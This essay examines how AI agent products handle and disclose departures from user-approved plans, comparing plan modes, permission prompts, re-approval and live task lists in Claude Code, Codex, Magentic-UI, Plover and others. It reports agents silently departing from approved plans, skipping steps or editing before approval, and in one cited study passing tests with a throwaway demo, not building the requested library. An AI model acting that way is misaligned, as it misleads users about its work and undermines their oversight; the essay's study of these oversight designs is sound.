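# How AI agent products tell users that they have departed from an approved plan

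## Approved plans, departures from them and the ways a user can learn of one

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands or clicking through web pages, to complete a task. Many agent products have the agent propose a plan and wait for the user to accept it before starting. The agent often departs from that plan, for example because a tool fails or a file contains something unexpected, and then does something the user hasn't approved. Coding, browsing and workflow products handle these departures quite differently.

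A language model by itself answers one prompt and stops. Its output can call for a command, but other software, called the harness, has to run it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* records a broad use of "harness" that covers everything in an agent except the model. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, describes a cycle in which the product calls the model, performs the file reads and edits that the model's output indicates, and repeats this until the task is complete or the user cancels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, counts permission gating among the harness's jobs, along with file access and the loop itself. A rule in the harness applies every time, whereas an instruction to the model works only as far as the model follows it.

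### How a user approves a plan

Coding agents usually collect approval through a plan mode, in which the agent may explore a project but should not yet change it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user enters plan mode by pressing Shift+Tab or beginning a request with "/plan". The agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a proposal, which Claude Code displays with a short menu. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, where an action classifier (a second model that vets actions) replaces most questions to the user. The user can also approve it but review each edit by hand, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. Ctrl+G opens the plan in a text editor so the user can rewrite it directly. Approval ends plan mode and the agent starts editing. Shift+Tab also leaves plan mode, but pressing it at the approval menu approves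 the plan, which is a little alarming.

Other products follow a similar sequence. In Salesforce's *Plan Mode*, part of a tool for building business software and workflows, the agent may ask about scope before presenting a plan. The plan contains goals, an approach, numbered tasks and "Non-Goals", the things the agent will leave alone. The user asks for changes until the scope looks right, then clicks "Approve Plan". xAI's *Plan Mode*, for the coding agent Grok Build, lets the user comment on individual lines of the plan before accepting it.

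Technically, the user approves a piece of text. In December 2025, the programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's plan mode in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* and found a plain text file, recurring reminders to the model that it was in a read-only phase, and an approval screen. After approval, the agent read the file back and started work from it. Enforcement before approval varies by product and has probably become stricter since then. Anthropic states that edits stay blocked until the user approves, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. xAI's product rejects edits to any file except the plan, though a shell command can still write to disk.

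Those protections apply before the user approves the plan, which constrains the agent much less afterwards. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about agent plans and found, among other things, that "An accepted plan does not bind its implementation". One interviewee had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out. Felder and colleagues suggest treating a plan as a forecast until the user accepts it, and from then on as a record of what the user allowed. That seems right, and it explains why a gap between plan and work is worth reporting even when the work is good, because the record is no longer accurate.

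### A login page and a missing library

Suppose a developer wants to make password guessing harder on a login page, and approves this plan:

1. Write login tests.
2. Install library A, a ready-made package for limiting login attempts.
3. Add a rate limit to the login file.
4. Run the tests.
5. Update the documentation.

The agent writes the tests, but Library A turns out to be incompatible with the project. The agent writes its own rate-limiting code instead and, to make that code work, edits a configuration file that other parts of the system also use. The tests pass, and the agent updates the documentation.

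The agent may not have done anything wrong by changing course. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted users' complaints about agents on Reddit into 23 categories, two of which conflict here. "Execution deviation" covers an agent that departs from the course it had set out with the user. "Environment adaptation failure" covers an agent that keeps to a plan after circumstances have made it unsuitable, which is roughly what a fourth attempt to install library A would have been. The problem in the login case is that the developer now has home-made security code and a changed shared setting, and may not know about either. One complaint, which the paper paraphrases as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else," is mostly about the agent not telling the user.

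A browsing agent can get into the same position. Suppose a user asks for a hotel's cancellation terms and approves a plan that names two booking sites. Neither site gives the terms, so the agent needs the hotel's own website. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an older side panel where, under the manual approval setting, the plan lists the websites the agent may use and any other site needs fresh approval. This case is easier than the login page because ordinary software can check an address against a list. The newer panel, already available on several of Anthropic's subscription tiers, has no plan to approve, and actions are approved automatically by default.

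### Agreeing to a plan and allowing an action

A permission prompt is a request to allow one action, such as running a command or changing a file. It differs from approval of a plan, though the two are easy to confuse because both appear as a box with a "yes" option. Claude Code's permission rules, for instance, match the name of a tool and a pattern in its arguments, so they can catch an edit to a configuration file but not a decision to give up on library A.

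A developer who reviews every edit by hand might be asked about a change to the shared configuration file, find it harmless and allow it, still believing that library A is in place. A developer who has switched on automatic acceptance of edits would ordinarily not be asked about that file. Neither developer has agreed to the new approach. Granting every permission in advance isn't agreement either, because permission to access or change something doesn't establish which solution the user wanted.

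Grok Build separates approval of a plan from permission to act without asking. Its automatic and always-approve settings do not skip the plan review, and they take effect again once plan mode ends. Claude Code combines the two, since the answer that approves the plan also sets how much the agent may do without asking. If a developer approves a plan by picking "Yes, and use auto mode", auto mode stays on even after the work no longer matches that plan.

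Products adopted this arrangement within a few years. Felder and colleagues cite research systems from 2024 onwards that let users edit an agent's steps and assumptions. HULA, a system from 2025, required engineers to approve a file-by-file coding plan, and Cocoa, from 2026, let users rework the plan during the task. Commercial plan modes spread over the same period, but in December 2025 Ronacher noted that the makers of Amp, a coding agent, were removing theirs. GitHub added a plan mode to its terminal agent, Copilot CLI, on 21 January 2026. The same release added flags, including "--yolo", that grant all permissions at once. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced automatic approval in 2026, command-line users had to turn it on. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions.

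### Four kinds of departure

A departure is any difference between what the agent does and the approved plan. The agent can add a step, drop one, change the order, or keep a step in name but do it by another method. The login case contains three of these. The agent added an edit to the shared configuration file and dropped the installation of library A. It put the rate limit in the login file, as step 3 specified, but used a different method from the one the developer had in mind. A change of order would also have seemed harmless. If the agent had written the tests after the rate limit, all five steps would still be there, but the tests would more likely have fitted whatever the code already did.

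Studies of agent failures mostly cover the first three kinds. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) groups doing too little and doing unplanned things as failure to adhere to instructions or the plan. *AgentLens* (2026), which collects reviews of coding agents' runs, found that the agents' main weakness in following instructions was workflow control. At least 15 of 32 reviews reported that the agent skipped or merged steps, edited or tested before approval, or failed to stop at a required checkpoint. In one case the agent jumped from Step 2 to Step 8.

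A changed method is easier to miss. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) scored agents on whether they covered every phase of an instructed plan, took the phases in order and avoided extra ones. Their plan for fixing a bug was to find it, reproduce it, patch it and check the patch. Any edit to the application's code counted as patching, so building a rate limit with library A and writing one from scratch would count as the same phase. This is reasonable in a study of phases, but a product that compared step lists in the same way would not alert the developer to the change in step 3.

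Felder and colleagues had coding agents carry out 32 plans that 16 developers had approved, and traced 51 specific requests that the developers had put into those plans. The agents failed to follow nine of the requests. In six cases, they simply left out planned tests, final checks or staged delivery. In another, an interface for restoring deleted items was missing.

The remaining two were changes of method. In one, the developer had asked the agent not to alter 83 places in the code one by one, so the approved plan called for a shared module to handle access to the data. The agent created the module, routed a single place through it and patched the others separately, across 34 files. Someone who checked only that the module existed would have marked the step complete. In the other, the plan had ruled out a particular way of setting a list's sort order, and the agent used it anyway. All 32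 implementations passed every test of the behaviour that the original task required. The sample is small, covering two features in one application, but it shows that code can pass its tests even when the agent has departed from the approved plan. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports a more extreme result, in which agents with access to the tests passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library they had been asked to build unused or absent.

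Part of the difficulty is how plans are worded. "Add a rate limit to the login file" describes both versions, so a plan diff, which displays the differences between two versions of a plan, would show no change on that line. A more specific plan would help. If the developer's plan had listed shared configuration among its non-goals, the agent's edit would have contradicted the plan's text. But every extra detail is another thing the agent can depart from, often for reasons the user wouldn't care about.

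Whether an agent has departed from its plan also depends on which version of the plan its work is measured against. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) instructs an automated judge to check the agent's steps against its first plan until the agent replans, and then against each new plan in turn. JetBrains' *Plan Mode*, for the coding agent Junie, treats the plan as a living design document when requirements change. Both approaches make sense for keeping an agent consistent with itself, but the user consented only to the version they read. An agent that rewrites step 2 and then follows the new step faithfully has still departed from the approved plan, unless the user gives re-approval, which is a second consent, given during the work, to the changed plan.

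### Three ways to hear about it

A user can learn of a departure while the agent is paused, while it is working, or after it has finished. A blocking notice pauses the agent until the user answers. In the login case, the agent might report that library A is incompatible and ask whether it should write its own code and change the shared configuration. A passive notice is a message or display that changes while the agent keeps working. For example, the line "Install library A" becomes "Write rate limiter", and the developer may miss the change. A final report is the agent's account, at the end, of what it did and changed.

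Products that stop and ask again use blocking notices, which require the user's re-approval before the agent continues. Products that revise the plan in view of the user and carry on use passive notices, chiefly a live task list, a visible checklist that the agent updates as it works. The third design uses blocking notices for risky actions and leaves other departures to the final report and the user's own review of the result. Under that design, the product might ask for approval of the edit to the shared configuration file if it counts the edit as risky. The user would learn about the loss of library A at the end, if the agent included it in the report.

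## The case for stopping and asking again

The argument for re-approval is that consent covers only what the user accepted. A developer who approved "Install library A" agreed to one way of protecting the login page. If the agent writes its own security code instead, it is relying on consent that the developer gave to something else. On this view, the quality of the new code matters little, and the agent should ask first even if its code is better than the library.

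Felder and colleagues defend a fairly moderate version of this. They treat acceptance as permission for a bounded proposal, and want products to ask for fresh approval when the plan's scope, its assumptions or the evidence behind it change. Updating the documentation before running the tests would probably change none of these, so the agent wouldn't need to ask again. It would need to ask if library A turned out not to work with the project, which overturns an assumption, or if it had to edit shared configuration, which widens the scope.

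Asking again also has a practical benefit, because some developers read the plan instead of the code. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen it in the plan. This is a sensible way to save time if the agent follows the plan, but if the agent changes its method without saying so, the developer skips code that nobody has approved.

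The last argument for stopping is that a departure from the plan is easier to undo early in the run. When library A fails, the agent has written some tests, but nothing yet depends on the choice of rate limiter. By the end of the run, the login file, the shared configuration and the documentation all depend on it, and a developer who would have preferred library B has to rework them. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Magentic-UI*, which describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. They argue that, because an agent may work for minutes or hours, settling a misunderstanding beforehand takes much less effort than correcting it afterwards. They were discussing the original plan, but the same reasoning applies to a revised one. It is weaker for code, where version control makes many changes easy to reverse, than for a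 browsing agent that has already submitted a form.

### Where the boundary lies

A product that stops for departures needs a way to detect what lies outside the plan. On 24 November 2025, Anthropic opened its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, to all subscribers on its Max tier and added a feature called "Follow a plan". According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*, the user approved a plan and the agent then carried out the whole workflow "within those approved boundaries", without asking for anything until it was done. The notes did not specify what would happen if the agent reached those boundaries. By March 2026, Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude in Chrome* gave a fuller rule, under a setting now named "Ask before acting". The agent would work without asking until it finished or met something outside the plan, but it would still ask about certain high-risk actions.

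The boundary covered both websites and approach. *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026), based on a developer's reading of the extension's source code, reports that the model submitted each plan through a tool with two required fields: the domains it meant to visit and a high-level description of its actions, in three to seven items. When the user accepted the plan, the extension authorised those domains in advance. It checked permissions each time the agent used a tool, and it treated a move from one domain to another as a separate permission type. Before a click or keystroke, it also checked that the tab was still on the expected domain, in case the page had redirected the agent.

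The harness enforced the list of websites, but following the approach seems to have depended on the model. The permission system that sshh12 describes is based on domains and types of action, and doesn't compare the agent's actions with the items in the approach. Anthropic promises that the agent will ask before any deviation from the stated plan, including the approach, but the code appears to have enforced only the list of websites.

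In the hotel search, suppose neither booking site gives the cancellation terms and the agent goes to the hotel's own website. Software can detect the new domain and ask the user before the agent continues. But if the agent stays on an approved booking site and reads the terms for a different week because it finds none for the requested dates, the domain doesn't change. The user then finds out only if the model recognises that it has departed from the approved approach and asks.

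In the older side panel, which still offers plan approval, high-risk actions have separate rules. The agent checks with the user before downloading a file or entering sensitive information, even on a site the plan lists. It may not make purchases or create accounts, whatever the plan says. The newer panel offers the automatic approval that Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced, in which a classifier compares each action with the user's original request rather than with a plan.

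A coding plan can include things that software can check, even though it has no list of addresses. Waypoint, the planning tool that Felder and colleagues built, lists a plan's assumptions along with the evidence for each. If the agent has no evidence from the project's files for an assumption, it must link the assumption to a later check or state what follows if it is false. A login plan in this format might include the line "Library A works with this project, to be confirmed by installing it in step 2". If the installation fails, the check fails too, so nobody has to rely on the model to decide whether something important has happened.

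Waypoint doesn't stop at that point to get a new plan approved, but it does require the agent to give an explicit reason before overriding a failed check, and it leaves some checks for a person to judge. When Felder and colleagues ran their 32 approved plans, no one intervened during the work. The agents followed 31 of the 33 traceable requests in Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 in plans from the products' own plan modes. The comparison isn't clean, because the two sets of requests differed in size and content. It does suggest that agents follow a plan more closely when it has explicit checks, which would leave fewer departures to ask about.

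### Going back to planning

Magentic-UI is an example of an agent system that returns to the user. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in chat or have the system regenerate the plan. The system starts work when the user accepts the plan.

From then on the Orchestrator tracks the current step, and on each round it notes in a short progress record whether the step is complete and whether the task needs a new plan. If a new plan is needed, the system leaves execution mode, writes one using the steps so far, and needs the user's approval before it resumes. Otherwise it moves on to the next step or gives another instruction to one of its specialised agents, such as the one that controls the browser.

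This is a clear implementation of re-approval, but it still depends on the Orchestrator deciding that the plan no longer fits. If an agent reaches the goal of a step by an unexpected method, the Orchestrator may simply mark the step complete. To limit interruptions, the designers also told the system to try its other agents before asking the user for help. They chose this instruction through informal testing and admit that they had no reliable signal for when to interrupt.

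An agent that stops and asks again could interrupt the user often. Mozannar and colleagues measured how often the system replanned on several sets of test tasks. On WebGames, a collection of small interactive puzzles, it replanned in 52.9% of tasks. These runs had no user, but a user would have had to approve at least one more plan in about half the tasks. The puzzles were difficult and the models dated from spring 2025, so an ordinary task with a current model might well need far fewer new approvals.

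Snowflake, a data-platform company, has chosen nearly the opposite rule for its coding agent, CoCo Desktop, which will not switch to plan mode while it is executing steps from an approved plan. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the agent can otherwise propose the switch when a task has several valid approaches with significant tradeoffs, involves decisions about structure, or has unclear requirements. The user can accept or decline.

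When library A fails, the agent has to choose between using another library and writing the code itself. At the start of a task, that choice could be a reason to plan, but CoCo Desktop won't propose going back to planning halfway through an approved plan. Snowflake doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that an agent that reopened its plan at every obstacle would take a long time to finish anything.

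The user still has some control. Pressing Cancel pauses the work and saves the partial plan, and the agent can later continue from the last completed step. The user can also edit the plan file before the build starts. The rule about modes still allows the agent to ask an ordinary question in chat. But the developer has no reason to press Cancel, because they don't know that library A has failed.

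### What a second proposal should contain

A developer who sees "Library A failed. Continue?" can't tell what continuing would involve. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, July 2026) offers the most detailed answer to this problem. Plover controls desktop and web applications through screenshots, mouse movements and keystrokes. Its designers were worried about agents that adapt without telling the user, and about correction by prompt, where a user tries to fix one mistake and the agent regenerates the whole workflow.

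In Plover, the user describes a task, a planning model writes the steps, and the user approves a version, which the system then locks. A separate component carries out the steps. If the user spots a mistake, they can write an instruction, edit the remaining steps, or draw on the current screenshot to show, for example, which of two similar boxes the agent should have filled in.

The planner then proposes a revision instead of overwriting the current plan. Plover shows the proposal next to the current plan, with a short diff of the steps that would change, and updates a summary of what it has inferred about the user's wishes. The agent acts on the proposal after the user approves it.

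Plover splits the plan at any time *t* into the steps already executed, *C*, and the steps still pending, *U*:

*P*<sub>t</sub> = (*C*<sub>t</sub>, *U*<sub>t</sub>)

When new information *X* arrives, such as an instruction or a marked screenshot, the planner computes an updated plan under one restriction:

*P*<sub>t+1</sub> = Update(*P*<sub>t</sub>, *X*<sub>t</sub>), with *C*<sub>t+1</sub> = *C*<sub>t</sub>

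Under this restriction, a revision can change any or all of the pending steps but none of the executed ones. Steps finished after the revision join *C* and become fixed too. If the agent did something wrong in step 2, the planner can add a later step to repair it but can't remove step 2 from the record. This is useful for consent because an agent can't hide a departure by rewriting the plan to match what it did.

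The guarantee covers only the plan's history. *Task-State Governance* (2026) contrasts this with its own system, which protects facts inside the applications that an agent uses. In the login case, Plover's rule would preserve the entry "Write login tests" even if a later step overwrote the tests.

Plover can also start a revision without the user, if the agent appears to be stuck. It looks for two signs together. One is repetition. The system reduces recent actions to broad types, such as click, scroll and wait, and looks for a sequence that recurs more often than a set threshold. The other is a screen that hardly changes. For each screenshot the system computes a compact fingerprint, *h*, and counts the positions at which it differs from the previous one:

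*d*<sub>t</sub> = Hamming(*h*<sub>t</sub>, *h*<sub>t−1</sub>)

If *d* stays below a threshold *τ* over several steps, the system treats the screen as static. Either sign alone could be harmless, because an agent may be retrying a slow button or waiting for a page to load. When both appear, Plover halts the step, marks it as failed and suggests a recovery step with a short reason. The paper describes the system as both inserting and proposing this step, so it is slightly unclear whether the agent always waits for an answer.

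This rule detects agents that are making no progress. The agent working on the login page might never trigger it. After library A fails, that agent makes steady progress by writing new code, editing a file and getting the tests to pass, but it is following a plan the developer hasn't seen.

Plover saves approved revisions in a branching version history. Each version has a label giving its cause, such as an instruction, an annotation or a replan, and a line back to the point where it split off. A developer who opened the history a month later could see when library A was removed from the plan. Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge that users can change the course of the work by taking over the mouse and keyboard, but Plover doesn't yet bring those changes back into the plan.

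### Whether a person's answer improves the work

Before finishing Plover, its designers watched six people from their university community use an early prototype for 30 to 60 minutes each. All six had some experience with agents or interface automation, and the task included a deliberate error for them to correct. Participants had trouble accurately understanding proposed plans and revisions, and most struggled to judge whether the agent was making progress. All of them found that they could indicate a location more precisely by drawing on the screenshot than with words alone, although several weren't sure how their marks would affect the plan.

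The study shaped the finished design, so it can't show that the design solved these problems. It also slightly weakens the case for re-approval, because people who find a revised plan hard to follow may still approve it, and approval given without much attention is fairly weak consent.

The second Plover study tested whether a person could help the agent finish tasks it had not finished alone. Venkatesan and colleagues chose 38 computer-use tasks that an earlier Claude model had reportedly failed, and had Plover attempt them unsupervised. It fully completed 12, partly completed 10 and failed 16. The paper's first author then supervised a second attempt at the 26 tasks Plover had not fully completed, correcting the agent as it worked.

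The second attempts improved 23 of the 26 results. Seventeen became full successes, six became partial successes, and three still failed. The author made an average of 2.04 interventions per task, most of them small. A typical written correction was a sentence or two and took under 15 seconds. Marking a screenshot took under 30 seconds.

The paper stresses that this is an upper bound. The person making the corrections had helped design the system and knew what to look for. The test also didn't include a comparison in which the agent retried the 26 tasks on its own. Agents' results vary between runs, so some of the failures might have turned into successes without any help. The test mostly measured the effect of an expert stepping in, whereas re-approval depends on an agent stopping and an ordinary user giving a useful answer. Still, the test shows that a short correction can often save a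 run that has gone wrong.

The unsuccessful repairs may be more informative. The agent drifted off course in 12 of the 26 tasks. In four of those, the drift began with a planning mistake, and these four included two of the three tasks that the author couldn't rescue. By the time the author corrected one step, errors had spread to the steps that depended on it. This fits the claim that asking early saves work, although the evidence is only two tasks.

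Mozannar and colleagues tried to measure the value of a person's help by simulating a user. They gave Magentic-UI 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require web browsing, reading files and running code. The system answered 30.3% correctly on its own. The researchers then had a second language model play the user, and gave that model a human-written plan for solving each task. Accuracy rose to 51.9%, and the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

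The simulated user did more than answer the agent's few questions. It also commented on the plan before work began and supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to produce one, which happened in 18% of tasks. Those substitute answers could account for a good part of the large gain. In another version, the simulated user had no special information but ran on a stronger model than the agents. Accuracy was then 42.6%, with requests for help in 4.3% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound because a real user can step in at any time. That seems optimistic to me as a general claim, since few people who delegate a task already have a worked solution.

 

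Twelve real users also tried Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes in a file and working out the savings from aquarium passes. They rated its usability at 74.58 out of 100 on a standard scale. Ten of them changed a plan while the system was working, with mixed success, and three wanted plan changes to be more visible.

Three participants also found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after requesting a change. This complaint fits the consent argument, since a user who asks for a change has already agreed to it. The case for re-approval is much stronger when the change was the agent's idea. Still, three participants saw the system fail to apply changes they had made, including one of those who disliked the extra approval. For a change the user requested, it may be enough to show the new plan and continue.

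Magentic-UI's action approvals drew similarly mixed responses. Its developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does, while a click goes to a second model that decides whether to ask. Participants wanted these prompts for actions such as payments and sending email, but six thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need one. Four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing. Such an option matters even more when the plan has changed, because the most useful answer is often to tell the agent to do it another way.

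### Holding the work while someone decides

An agent that stops to ask a question may wait a long time for an answer. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain for building agents and workflows, saves the work and pauses until someone responds. A programmer builds the workflow from units called nodes and calls a function named "interrupt" wherever a person might need to make a decision. The call can depend on a condition, such as a failed installation.

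When the workflow reaches an interrupt, LangGraph saves the workflow's current state under a thread ID, passes the question to the application the person is using, and waits indefinitely. The application sends back the person's answer with the same ID, and LangGraph reloads the state and passes the answer to the waiting node. The person can approve, reject or edit part of the saved state, so the third option that Magentic-UI's participants wanted is straightforward to build.

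When LangGraph resumes after an interrupt, it restarts the node from its beginning, so any code before the interrupt runs again. If a node creates a customer record and then asks for approval, the customer may end up with two records. LangChain advises programmers to put such actions after the interrupt, or to write them so that repeating them does no harm.

Conditions can also change during the pause. LangChain recommends checking prices, stock levels or policies again before acting on an answer that took a long time to arrive. In the login case, a colleague might edit the shared configuration file overnight, and the developer's approval the next morning would then be based on an outdated description of the file. For workflows with an outside approval system, LangChain advises that a changed request needs a new job, and that an answer to the old request shouldn't rewrite it.

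LangGraph can pause an agent, but the programmer still has to decide what should trigger the pause. It is easy to write a condition that detects a failed installation, but hard to write one that detects when the agent has chosen a method the user wouldn't expect.

### The login page with a second approval

Suppose the login agent follows this design. It has finished the tests when it discovers that library A is incompatible. It stops before writing any replacement code, examines the project to see what a replacement would involve, and presents a revised plan:

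| Approved plan | Proposed plan | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write login tests | Write login tests | Finished; stays in the record |
| 2. Install library A | None | Failed: incompatible with the project |
| None | Write rate-limiting code | Added |
| None | Edit the shared configuration file | Added; other parts of the system use this file |
| 3. Add a rate limit to the login file | Add a rate limit to the login file using the new code | Method changed |
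| 4. Run the tests | Run the tests | None |
| 5. Update the documentation | Update the documentation | None |

Adding "using the new code" to step 3 let the diff show a change of method that the original wording would have hidden.

The developer can approve the proposal, but should also be able to ask for library B, allow the new code while ruling out the configuration change, or stop the task. If they approve the whole proposal, a separate permission prompt for the configuration file would be redundant. The harness could reasonably treat the approval as covering that edit, and still ask for permission if the agent tried to change other settings.

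The agent might not discover that it needs the configuration change until it has written the rate limiter, and it would then have to interrupt the developer again. Looking ahead before asking reduces that risk, and two participants in the Magentic-UI study preferred to receive several questions together. But the agent can't investigate every consequence of a change without doing most of the work of making it.

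If the developer is at their desk, the question might delay the work by a couple of minutes. If they have gone home, almost everything waits until morning, because the remaining steps depend on which rate limiter they choose. A developer who would have accepted the home-made code anyway gains little from that delay except knowing that the code exists. The pause is easier to justify when there is a real chance that the developer will choose differently. That is probably the case here, since many teams would rather use an established library than maintain their own security code.

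## The case for carrying on and showing the revised plan

An agent writes its plan before it has done the work, so the plan rests partly on guesses. The login agent may not have been able to tell that library A was incompatible until it tried to install it. On this view, revising a plan halfway through is normal and often means the agent has learned something. The user should be able to see the revision, but the agent shouldn't have to wait for permission each time.

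Showing the revised plan addresses the argument about consent. The developer wanted a login page that resists password guessing, and the five steps were the agent's proposal for getting there. The developer probably cared about some of those steps much more than others. If the agent shows each change as it makes it, the developer can object to the few that matter and ignore the rest.

Carrying on helps most when the user is away. A developer who went home for the night comes back to a working login page and a task list that no longer includes library A, rather than to a question. They have gained a night's work if they are happy with the home-made code. If they would have preferred library B, the agent has to redo part of the work, which is annoying but usually tolerable.

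OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.1* supports much the same approach. It includes a sample instruction telling the model to be "extremely biased for action", and recommends a planning tool for long tasks because the model's progress can otherwise be hard to track.

All of this depends on the agent keeping the list current and on every change showing up in it. Otherwise, the agent follows a different plan from the one the user approved, and nothing on the screen shows it.

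### Codex's planning tool

OpenAI's Codex maintains a live task list with a tool called `update_plan`. The model calls the tool, the harness displays the list, and the work continues. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, each call carries a list of steps, each with a short text and a status of "pending", "in_progress" or "completed". At most one step can be in progress at a time. The model can also include an optional explanation. Nothing in the format identifies the version that the user approved or marks a step as new.

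The format also has no status for an abandoned step. When library A fails, the agent can't truthfully mark "Install library A" as completed, and OpenAI's sample prompt doesn't allow it to finish with steps still pending. It could write "cancelled" into the text of the step, but the simplest solution is to leave the step out of the next list. The same prompt requires the model to close every earlier intention as done, blocked or cancelled, and to give a reason for the last two, but the tool only has a status for done.

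OpenAI uses written instructions to fill some of these gaps. According to a copy of the Codex prompt for GPT-5.1 on the website Tech Dev Notes, the model must explain its reasons whenever it changes the plan partway through a task. After an update, it should summarise the change in a message instead of repeating the whole plan. If its understanding of the task changes and steps need splitting, merging or reordering, it should update the plan before continuing.

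Under another instruction in that prompt, a model that changes the plan, for example by making a small edit in place instead of writing a promised helper function, should "say so explicitly in the next update or the recap". OpenAI added this instruction in *chore(core) Update prompt for gpt-5.1 (#6588)*, a change to Codex's public code. The prompt already included a request for an explanation. The wording is fairly loose, because "or the recap" lets the agent wait until all the work is finished.

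OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.1 also calls for an update at least every six steps or eight tool calls, and a final checklist in which each planned item is either done or closed with a reason. An agent that followed this would eventually have to account for library A, even if it had deleted that step from the list hours earlier.

The sample prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, instructs the model to present new and revised plans only through the planning tool and not to message the user about them during the work. Until the final message, the login developer could learn about library A only from the changed list, or from the optional explanation if the model wrote one and the harness displayed it.

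OpenAI warns against prompting a model to announce its plan or give status updates, because this can make it stop abruptly before the work is done. This is probably because a model normally ends its turn when it sends the user a message, but keeps working after a tool call returns a result. Updating a task list through a tool call is therefore a convenient way to inform the user without halting the agent.

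That reason may be getting weaker. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's API labels each of the model's messages as commentary or as the final answer, which is meant to keep the model from stopping early. OpenAI has also tuned the model to send a short update every one to three steps. The sample prompt began as the default for an earlier model, so its ban on messages about the plan could be left over from that model.

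### Why the list is now often missing

OpenAI reversed its default for the planning tool within a year. *Agent IDE*, a copy of the Codex code repository, includes a change from 21 October 2025 that made the tool always available and removed its setting. *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, which cites OpenAI's code change, reports that OpenAI made the tool optional and turned it off by default on 31 August 2026. The change reached users the next day, according to *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (2026), and they can turn the tool back on in Codex's configuration file.

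*The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* gives conflict with other planning systems as the main reason for the change. Some teams connect Codex to Jira or Linear, which are task trackers. The model then had two places to record progress and would use one, the other or both, so Codex's list could disagree with the team's board. In automated runs, nobody was reading the list, but the model still made tool calls to update it.

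These are good reasons to let people turn the tool off, but they don't really apply to a developer at a terminal who has no other tracker. The article recommends keeping the tool on for long interactive sessions of that kind.

The change also affects plans that the user has approved. In Codex's plan mode, the model writes the proposal as ordinary text, and `update_plan` keeps the plan current once work begins. According to the article, when the tool is off, an approved plan stays in its original form and doesn't show completed steps. The article also describes the plan panel disappearing entirely, which is hard to reconcile with that. A stale plan would be worse for the login developer than a missing panel, because "Install library A" would mislead them by staying on the screen after the agent had given up on it.

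Users may not realise that anything has changed. *Codex CLI v0.152.0* warns that the model may stop writing plan updates without an error. The model can still mention a revised plan in its messages, but the list meant to show the revision is gone.

Anthropic has made a similar choice. Claude Code's to-do tools are on by default only with Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic says this is because newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. It recommends turning the tools on only for an application that reads the tool calls to log activity or draw its own progress display.

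It seems that these lists were mainly there to help the model. In a long session, Codex condenses the earlier conversation to save space, and the model could use the task list to see which steps it had already finished. Users got a progress display as a side effect. When models no longer need the list, users lose the display too, unless the company decides that users need it. This is a problem for the argument that agents should carry on and show the revised plan, because two of the best-known coding agents now carry on without showing a list by default.

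### How an editor receives a revised plan

Developers can also run an agent inside a separate editor, which has to receive the plan in a format it can read. The Agent Client Protocol is a shared standard for this. It uses the term "client" for the program the user sees. The code editor Zed is one client, and adapters connect Claude's agent and Codex to the protocol.

An agent sends its plan in a message called `plan_update`, which contains an identifier for the plan and a list of entries. Each entry has a description, a priority and a status. The agent may add, remove or modify entries as it works, but every update must contain the complete list, and the client must replace the plan's old contents with it.

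This is a sensible way to keep two programs in agreement, because a client that misses one message will be correct again after the next and never has to combine two versions. But the protocol doesn't require the agent to send a plan diff or a reason for the change. anna239's proposal that expanded these messages includes an optional field for extra data. An agent could put a reason there, but the client would need to know what to do with it.

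The first version of the protocol has the same replacement rule and three statuses as Codex's tool. The second version adds a "cancelled" status, so the agent can keep an abandoned step in the list. This is an improvement for the login developer, provided the agent uses the status instead of deleting the step.

The expanded messages, which became a stable part of the protocol on 20 November 2026, also let an agent send several plans with different identifiers. A plan can be free text instead of a checklist. An agent could therefore send the approved plan under one identifier and a live task list under another, and the client could show both.

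The proposal also recommends that an agent remove a plan it has abandoned. An agent that followed this advice after abandoning the approved plan would ask the client to remove what the user needed for comparison. anna239 reasons that a finished plan can stay because it still shows what the agent did. That's true if the agent has kept the plan up to date, but an updated plan may no longer show what the user approved.

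### Two lists and the difference between them

Suppose the login agent works through an editor that uses this protocol. The first list matches the approved plan, and the agent has just started the second step:

1. Write login tests (completed)
2. Install library A (in progress)
3. Add a rate limit to the login file (pending)
4. Run the tests (pending)
5. Update the documentation (pending)

The installation fails. The agent decides to write its own code, realises that this will require a configuration change, and sends a new list:

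1. Write login tests (completed)
2. Write rate limiter (in progress)
3. Edit the shared configuration file (pending)
4. Add a rate limit to the login file (pending)
5. Run the tests (pending)
6. Update the documentation (pending)

If the editor replaces the original list with the revised one, the developer sees only the revised list, which is reasonable, with one step finished and five to go. A developer who was reading email when the list changed would have to remember the original plan to notice that library A was gone.

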